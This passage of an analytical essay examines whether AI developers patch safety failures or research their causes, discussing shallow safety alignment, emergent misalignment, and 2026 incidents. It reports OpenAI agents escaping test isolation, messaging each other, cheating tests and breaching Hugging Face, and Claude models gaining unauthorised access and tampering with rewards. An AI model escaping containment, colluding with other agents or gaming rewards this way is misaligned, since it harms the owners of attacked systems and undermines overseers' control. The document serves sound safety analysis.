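Evidence from real research is mixed. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of research in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011. On average, a study had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve in five decades, despite repeated advice to use larger samples. In research on adversarial examples, by contrast, adaptive tests, even if weak, became standard within a few years. One possible reason is that researchers in that field get a full paper for breaking a published defence,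 whereas the simulation gives a replication half the credit of a new finding.

Better theory can also change the outcome. In *The natural selection of good science* (2020), Stewart and Plotkin let the laboratories spend effort on theory, which helps them choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true. Careful work could then survive even without replication. The formulas above explain part of this. If half of all hypotheses are true instead of a tenth, the careless laboratory publishes less than three times as many papers as the careful one, instead of almost nine times as many. Research into causes supplies this sort of theory, so doing some of it may make further research into causes easier to reward.

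The simulation is about rigour, however, and its laboratories never choose between an easy topic and a hard one. Smaldino and McElreath suggest that people who pursue questions requiring years of work could end up without jobs, but they did not model this. They also note that real committees consider the importance and quality of research as well as its volume, which may be enough to protect good work in some fields.

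### Two explanations that won recognition

If AI researchers always undervalued explanations, even the best explanations would struggle to win prizes. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) asked why several kinds of attack, previously studied separately, all worked so easily. They traced many of them to one weakness: safety training mainly changes the first few words of a model's answer.

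In one experiment, researchers gave 330 harmful requests to base models, which have had no safety training. Meta's Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Google's Gemma-7B, the figure fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. That opening was enough to make a base model look nearly as safe as a safety-trained one. The researchers then compared models with and without safety training token by token, and found that most of the difference was in the first few tokens.

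They also proposed a cause in the training process. People who write example answers never start to help with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through, so the model has no such examples to copy. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a bad opening, so there is nothing to penalise later in the answer. The model therefore gets little practice at recovering from a bad start.

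This diagnosis suggested training models on answers that begin badly and then turn into refusals, which often made them more resistant to several known attacks. *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots, and how to fix them* (O'Regan, 2025) quotes two of the senior researchers on the limits of this repair. Prateek Mittal called deeper training necessary but not sufficient, and Peter Henderson described a balance between safety and usefulness.

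Credit came quickly for the paper, which appeared online in June 2024 and won one of three Outstanding Paper awards at ICLR in April 2025. According to ICLR (2025), the committee started with 36 papers that senior reviewers had recommended or that had received exceptional scores, and its criteria included theoretical insight as well as practical impact. Another of the three winners, on how fine-tuning changes a model's answers, was also mainly explanatory. O'Regan adds that the developer OpenAI helped fund the research with a grant, and that Qi, who led it, now works on AI safety there.

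Still, the paper offered reviewers a lower attack success rate along with its explanation, and nobody can say whether the explanation would have won alone. The weakness has also persisted despite the recognition. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes the safety training of current models as "known to be shallow" and builds a defence that exploits this. The defence still relies on the start of the answer, but replaces the opening refusal with an explicit assessment of the request. *ShallowDefend* thus cites the earlier diagnosis without following its recommendation to deepen the training.

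Work on emergent misalignment appeared in an even more prominent venue. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to code. For example, it gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans. The first version of the paper came out in February 2025, and the expanded version by Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) appeared in Nature the following January.

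In the experiments, the broad misbehaviour did not develop when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Insecure code alone therefore can't be the cause, and the context in which the model writes it must matter too. According to a press release on Nature Asia, it remains unclear how the behaviour spreads from one task to others, and Betley and colleagues call many aspects unresolved.

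Nature therefore published a surprising effect with a partial diagnosis. This is good evidence that journals will reward research on why models go wrong, but weaker evidence that they reward finished explanations. Researchers who now try to complete the explanation may find it harder to get that reward, because the surprising effect has already been published.

Like the more recent ICLR prize, an ICML best paper award in 2018 went to work that explained a failure, Athalye and colleagues' diagnosis of hidden gradients. Together, these cases are good evidence that the field gives substantial credit to at least some successful explanations. But they are all famous successes, and the awards don't show how the field treats explanations that were merely good or projects that found no explanation. A committee that reads a few dozen nominated papers also has much more time for each than an ordinary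 reviewer.

### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

One well-known attempt to understand models from the inside, using sparse autoencoders, gave disappointing results. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers hope each feature will match something a person can name, such as a city or a flattering tone, so that they can tell what the model is representing.

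Google DeepMind's interpretability team invested heavily in sparse autoencoders and in 2024 released a large collection of them for others to use. It then tested whether they helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. The team compared them with linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that learn directly from the model's internal activity and labelled examples. In a March 2025 progress update, it reported that the probes did better. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

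The team deprioritized basic research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool. In December 2025 it described a broader shift in strategy, from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on nearer-term problems where it could measure progress.

Someone who favours the incentive explanation could argue that the test favoured the simpler method. A probe finds something that researchers have already defined and labelled, while a sparse autoencoder is attractive mainly because it might reveal something nobody thought to look for, so detection scores may miss much of its value. And a team that chooses problems because it can measure progress on them will tend to avoid deep questions with no agreed measure, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict.

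But the change also looks like a sensible response to evidence. If the features captured how the model represents harmful intent, they should have helped detect it. The team had built its reputation partly on this method and had reason to defend it, yet it published the negative result. If it had cared only about credit, it could have looked for a task on which the autoencoders outperformed the alternatives. It also didn't conclude that the method was useless.

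The second reading is more convincing for the decision about sparse autoencoders, because the team gave up a method after it did poorly on a relevant test. The wider change of strategy is harder to judge, because one disappointing method is a stronger reason to try another method for the same goal than to choose nearer goals. The episode supports the claim that research into causes is risky. It does not show that such research earns less credit when it works, because here it mostly had not worked.

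### Deadlines, jobs and grants in AI safety

Conference deadlines could discourage slow projects even if reviewers are fair. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS each take submissions once a year, roughly four months apart, so a student has about 15 deadlines in a five-year doctorate. A student whose projects each take two years can submit finished work at only a few of those deadlines. She can still submit when she is ready, but she will have fewer papers than a colleague who finishes something every six months.

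How much that hurts a researcher's job prospects depends on what employers count. Smaldino and McElreath cite figures showing that evolutionary biologists newly hired by CNRS, the French national research organisation, had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. These figures cover only people who got jobs in one field, and some of the rise may come from papers having more authors. There seem to be no comparable figures for AI safety. Many researchers in that field go to companies, which may care more about one impressive result than a long list of publications.

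Research into causes may not take longer in AI, either. Experiments on a language model can take days, while a biologist may wait months for cells or animals. *Emergent Misalignment* is listed among the research of MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors for around three months at a time. But the paper left a full explanation for future work, so a short project may be long enough to discover an effect without being long enough to explain it. Nobody appears to have measured how long different kinds of safety projects take, or how often researchers abandon them.

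Funders do support this work, though often for short periods. The OpenAI grant behind Qi and colleagues' paper came from a programme of "fast grants", which also offered one-year fellowships to doctoral students. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project with £15 million and offered up to £1 million for each project. That is enough to pay one researcher for many years or a large team for one, so you can't tell from the size of a grant how patient the funder is. That depends on when the money runs out, what the researchers must deliver by then and whether an honest failure hurts their chances of renewal.

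No published study seems to compare AI safety researchers on long and short grants, as Azoulay and colleagues did for biomedical scientists. Failed projects are also hard to count, because few lead to a paper. Journals in other fields have started to offer registered reports, in which they accept a study based on its plan and publish the result whatever it is. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) cites a study that found far more negative results in such papers than in the general literature. If safety conferences did the same for studies of causes, researchers could get credit for a careful attempt that found nothing, and others could see how often that happens.

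Citations could show whether credit comes late, but most of the relevant papers are too young. In Wang and colleagues' data, highly novel papers took the lead in citations only in their fourth year, and Qi and colleagues' paper will not reach that age until 2027. Someone could start sooner with older work by marking the papers in Zhang's collection that explain a failure and comparing their citations, year by year, with those of defence papers from the same conferences.

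## Do incentives explain the pattern, or are causes simply hard to find?

Developers might patch failures quickly for at least three reasons. The incentive explanation is that customers, officials and reviewers reward quick results that anyone can check. The knowledge explanation is that nobody knows what caused the failure or how to remove the cause. Google gives this kind of reason for excluding jailbreaks from its bounty, saying they need long-term work. The urgency explanation is that a patch is the right first response to a failure that is doing harm, just as firefighters put out a fire before anyone investigates how it started.

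All three explanations can be true of the same failure, so a single patch is poor evidence for any of them. But they imply different outcomes when circumstances change.

| Change | Incentive explanation | Knowledge explanation | Urgency explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside pressure rises | Faster patches, and work on the cause ends when the complaints do | Faster patches, and investigations that often fail | Faster patches, then work on the cause once the harm has stopped |
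| The safety budget grows | Most of the money goes to results that outsiders can check | More research, with deeper fixes arriving slowly | Bigger investigations after each emergency |
| Someone finds the cause and a remedy | The remedy waits if it would cost time or revenue | Developers apply the remedy soon | Developers apply the remedy after the emergency |

The last row is the strongest test, because ignorance can't explain why a developer leaves a known, removable cause in place. Cases where a developer gave up time or revenue for safety are also useful, because they show how it chose to use the time.

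### OpenAI and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack with their usual safeguards switched off. The models worked as agents, using software tools to act on their own. They got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a main reason was that the agents were trying to cheat by finding a way to pass the test without doing the task.

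OpenAI had patched an earlier form of the same problem days before. In late May, one of its teams noticed that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to similar activity, and according to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents had crashed a shared internal service, the company began to close the route they had used to take control of it. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found new ways to reach the internet and exchange messages.

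Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents the incident as a failure to act on warnings. The repair was also a typical fast patch, and a variant defeated it within about a day. But nobody outside the company knew of the problem, so public pressure can't have caused the hasty repair. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp the significance of the messages between agents. Some employees had seen the activity weeks earlier, but their knowledge didn't reach the people making the repair. Similarly, when nurses worked around missing supplies without telling anyone, their hospitals didn't learn of the problem. A wish to keep research moving may have contributed too, but OpenAI's report doesn't give the responders' reasons.

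OpenAI's response to the larger intrusion, which it detected on 19 July, disrupted its work much more. The company shut down the research model mainly responsible and locked away its weights. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It attributes the slowdown both to the incident and to early evidence that the company's coming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, so the delay doesn't show how much OpenAI would have given up because of the incident alone.

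OpenAI used the two-week pause mainly to better isolate its research systems and extend its monitoring. While the largest training run was on hold, the company did smaller runs to see how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked, which is closer to work on causes.

OpenAI also looked for the cause by reviewing millions of records of model activity, including chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they act. It identified four patterns behind the incident: cheating to earn rewards, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on goals from one another. In the hacking test, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

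Some of the behaviour had earned rewards in training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original and copied it, and the reward signal scored the copy as a success. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. It says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but that it still misses some. Fixing a faulty exercise addresses the cause of cheating in that exercise, but a model can still learn a general habit of cheating from exercises nobody has fixed.

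The evidence for this cause is suggestive. Probing rose as training went on, but OpenAI did not report training a second model without the faulty exercises to see whether it behaved better.

### What OpenAI bought with the time

The company's measures fall into three groups: patches, cause-level work, and containment, which limits what a model can reach, whatever it tries to do.

| Episode | Containment | Patches | Cause-level work |
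|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 5–7 July | Closed known routes and withdrew a shared credential | None described | None described |
| OpenAI, after 19 July | Shut down the model, isolated test systems, restricted internet access | Monitors that alert staff, who can stop a run | Traced cheating to rewards, and built new graders and training exercises |
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | Moved staff to security | None described | Reversed three days of training, and froze and repaired training exercises |
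| Anthropic, after its July disclosure | Paused evaluations, improved isolation, set rules for outside testers | A classifier that blocks escape attempts | Tested whether cheating in training leads to worse behaviour |

The patches available to OpenAI looked strong. When its models ran with the system prompt and surrounding software used in its products, their tendency to attack outside systems in the hacking test fell more than 100-fold in some experiments. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had improved its monitors with hindsight, so the monitoring result resembles a static evaluation.

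OpenAI's measures to address causes include grading how a model completed a task as well as whether it succeeded, rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is broken, and training them to distrust instructions from unverified agents. That training may be too narrow. Anthropic had little success training a model on scenarios like its own blackmail test, and training on the four patterns seen in July might work no better against a fifth pattern. OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may look different and says it prioritizes general techniques.

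According to the technical report, many of these alignment methods were in development well before the incident, and OpenAI is now applying them more broadly. This is some of the best evidence for the incentive explanation in this case, because the company already had partial remedies and extended them after a damaging public failure. But the methods may not have been ready in the spring, and it is reasonable for a developer to spend more on a danger once it has proved real.

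The urgency explanation fits the order of events after 19 July. OpenAI contained the models within days and published a diagnosis five weeks after it disclosed its part in the incident. If it had only wanted to end the complaints, it could have stopped at containment, which outsiders would have understood more easily than an account of reward signals.

Outside investigators had limited time to check that diagnosis. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents found a universal way to cheat on the hacking test within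 four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it.

OpenAI says that effort was wasted. The agents had read a public description of the test and expected a check on how they had found the answer, but OpenAI's version had no such check. Patching the scorer would therefore not have fixed the problem, because the agents were acting on what they believed about the scorer.

According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned measures would address the root cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. That estimate gives some support to the view that causes are hard to find, because six days is long enough to describe what agents did but probably too short to establish why, even with access to a developer's records.

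### A failure that OpenAI found by itself

OpenAI also described a case with much less outside pressure. It had given staff access to a model that could work for long periods, found that the model sometimes took unwanted actions, and paused access. OpenAI published its account on 20 July 2026, the day before it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face incident, so the public reaction to that disclosure can't explain the repairs.

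One repair was a monitor that tracks a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged every one they missed to be of low severity. The company also found that one cause was its models getting worse at retaining instructions during long sessions. When it trained the model to retain them better, the model stayed within its limits for longer.

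This case counts against a strong version of the incentive explanation, in which developers study causes only when outsiders force them to. The goblin habit also counts against it, because OpenAI traced the habit's cause even though it hurt nobody. But both causes turned out to be fairly easy to fix, and OpenAI chose which cases to publish. It also wanted to use the long-running model, and a model that forgets its instructions is a worse product as well as a less safe one.

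### Anthropic's freeze and its later pauses

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security evaluations. An outside company had left internet access open by mistake. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company responded by pausing outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly pausing its own. For several weeks it also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks in which a model practises and receives a score.

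It then built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test, blocks them and alerts a person. Outside testers must now state what a model may do and confirm that each task is solvable. The solvability check comes somewhat closer to addressing a cause than the classifier does, because impossible tasks encourage models to look for ways around the rules.

Anthropic's largest commitments came before the July incidents. In February, after Claude Mythos Preview showed signs of gaming its rewards, Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier copy of the model and changed the training environments before resuming. The model had learned, for example, to pile up disclaimers to satisfy a reward meant to encourage honesty.

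By the spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. An automated system flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide what to do about each, and faults accumulated. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month while staff rebuilt the system and repaired their own exercises. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after they were repaired.

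This looks like Repenning and Sterman's capability trap, and Anthropic escaped it as BP's refinery in Lima had, by accepting a temporary loss of output. No public failure forced the decision, but the deeper repair served Anthropic's commercial interests as well as safety, since a model that learns to cheat on programming exercises may also cheat when customers use it.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. This also began in April, so it was not a response to the July incidents. The effort took time away from products, but it mostly produced containment and better infrastructure. Anthropic didn't say in the announcement how many of the researchers who changed jobs studied the causes of misbehaviour.

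Anthropic suspected a cause and had a month to work on it, but could not remove every bad environment. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and other faults went undetected. Anthropic knew in general terms that environments that reward cheating were dangerous, but it had to find them one by one. The explanation that causes are hard to find therefore needs to distinguish not knowing a cause from being unable to remove it everywhere.

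Anthropic then ran the kind of comparison that OpenAI's diagnosis lacked. It trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. It also gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

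The two versions of the model differed only in that training, so this is strong evidence that rewarding cheating can produce much broader misbehaviour. It is weaker evidence about the July incidents, because the experiment concentrated faulty environments more than ordinary training would, and another language model simulated the results of the agent's actions. Anthropic says cheating is not the only cause of its incidents. It also names a tendency to explain away evidence that a situation was real and a willingness to do harm to finish a task. It had described both problems in earlier publications, but that had not been enough to remove them.

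The experiment also let Anthropic show what might have happened without prevention, which usually goes unseen. The company had reason to publish this comparison because it made the spring freeze look worthwhile at an awkward moment. A developer can therefore earn credit for working on causes if it is willing to fund such a comparison.

### The promise of 20% of computing power

Spending is harder to track than pauses. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, a problem it called superalignment. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about six unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more. OpenAI disbanded the team that month, after its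 leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

The incentive explanation predicts this result, because outsiders could not check how much computing power the team had, while customers could see at once whether a new product was any good. The promise also set no amount for the first year, so OpenAI could in theory have kept it by providing most of the computing power later, but disbanding the team made that unlikely. The knowledge explanation can account for some of the shortfall, since a company might hesitate to give scarce computing power to researchers who don't yet know which experiments to run. The reports don't show that OpenAI refused the requests for that reason.

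Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stated in its accounts from August 2026 what share of its total staff or computing power goes to alignment research. OpenAI did report that the computing power for its expanded monitoring is about 20% of that used to run the models it monitors. This happens to match the old promise, but the two figures are shares of different totals, and monitoring detects bad behaviour without explaining it. The comparison would fit the incentive explanation better if OpenAI also published how much it devotes to finding causes.

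### Automated researchers and the price of a patch

One aim of the superalignment team was to build an AI system that could do alignment research. By 2026, agents could do at least the part of that work that can be scored. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. A larger study that August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten kinds of failure. Another version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

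The ten failures were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and hiding uncertainty. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to train a small open model, trained it for about 30 minutes, received a score and then tried again. The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

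Chen and colleagues scored each of three to five benchmarks by how much of the gap to a perfect result the training closed:

closed share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which is lower when progress is uneven. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, and if one benchmark shows no improvement, the overall score is zero. A separate check disqualified methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

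The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents did not know about. These repairs are therefore more than pure patches by the test of variants. But the agents had to improve scores without having to explain any failure, and nobody tested whether the improvements would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

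For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap, while six researchers closed an average of 20%. Comparing a best result with an average exaggerates the difference, and Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at 20%.

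The people also had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best one. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and they acknowledge that researchers at leading developers might have done better with more time and resources.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and each researcher received $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours each therefore cost about $960, not counting the computers that trained the models, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

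If patches took less work, the people who now write them could help research causes instead, but patching could also become harder to give up. In the earlier invented example, a patch took 3 engineer-days, and the project to find the cause broke even after 40 months for the company and 13 months for society. If automation cuts the work to 0.3 engineer-days per patch, the project breaks even after 400 months for the company and 19 months for society, which puts their interests much further apart.

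If automation also makes the project ten times cheaper, the company again breaks even in 40 months and society in about two. The effect depends on whether agents become as good at finding causes as they are at improving scores. For now they need a benchmark to work on, which is why Chen and colleagues name new and rare failures as a gap. Patching will probably become cheap before finding causes does.

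The agents also depended on other people's research. Almost all their fixes for sycophancy used one published technique, and their fixes for jailbreaks drew on a study of how models represent refusal internally. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from a run on sycophancy, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%, though this was tried only once. A developer that stopped funding explanations because repairs had become cheap might eventually leave its agents with fewer good ideas to build on.

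An early test on a commercial model also suggests that reducing such failures can take relatively little time and data. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours and used about 2,400 training examples on an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The score covers only the ten chosen failures, so it doesn't show that the rest of Anthropic's safety training was unnecessary.

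### A comparison that could separate the explanations

The 2026 cases don't settle how much incentives matter, because the Hugging Face incident brought more publicity, more money and more knowledge of the cause, all within a few weeks. A better test would compare similar failures that drew different amounts of attention, and record whether researchers already knew a workable remedy for each.

If incentives are the main reason for patches, developers should leave many known remedies unused, especially for failures that few people have noticed. If ignorance is the main reason, they should apply known remedies at about the same rate with or without publicity. If urgency is the main reason, they should patch serious failures first and remove their causes just as often, but later. All three explanations predict much the same behavior in the first week, so an investigator would have to check months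 after the patch.

Harmful failures usually get more publicity, so comparing famous failures with obscure ones would not separate the effect of public pressure from that of severity. Investigators could avoid this by studying one failure that several developers share. For example, Anthropic trained a classifier after the government ordered it to restrict Fable 5, although Anthropic said a competitor's model could find the same software vulnerabilities. Testing how other developers' models handled the same requests before and after the order would show how Anthropic's response differed from theirs.

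A convincing study would also need many cases. If developers removed the cause of 60% of failures in one group of 20 and 30% in another group of 20, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 59 percentage points. With 100 failures in each group, the range would narrow to about 17 to 43. Developers have published far fewer detailed diagnoses than that, and they choose which ones to publish. The investigator would therefore need their internal records of failures, including those they patched but never disclosed.
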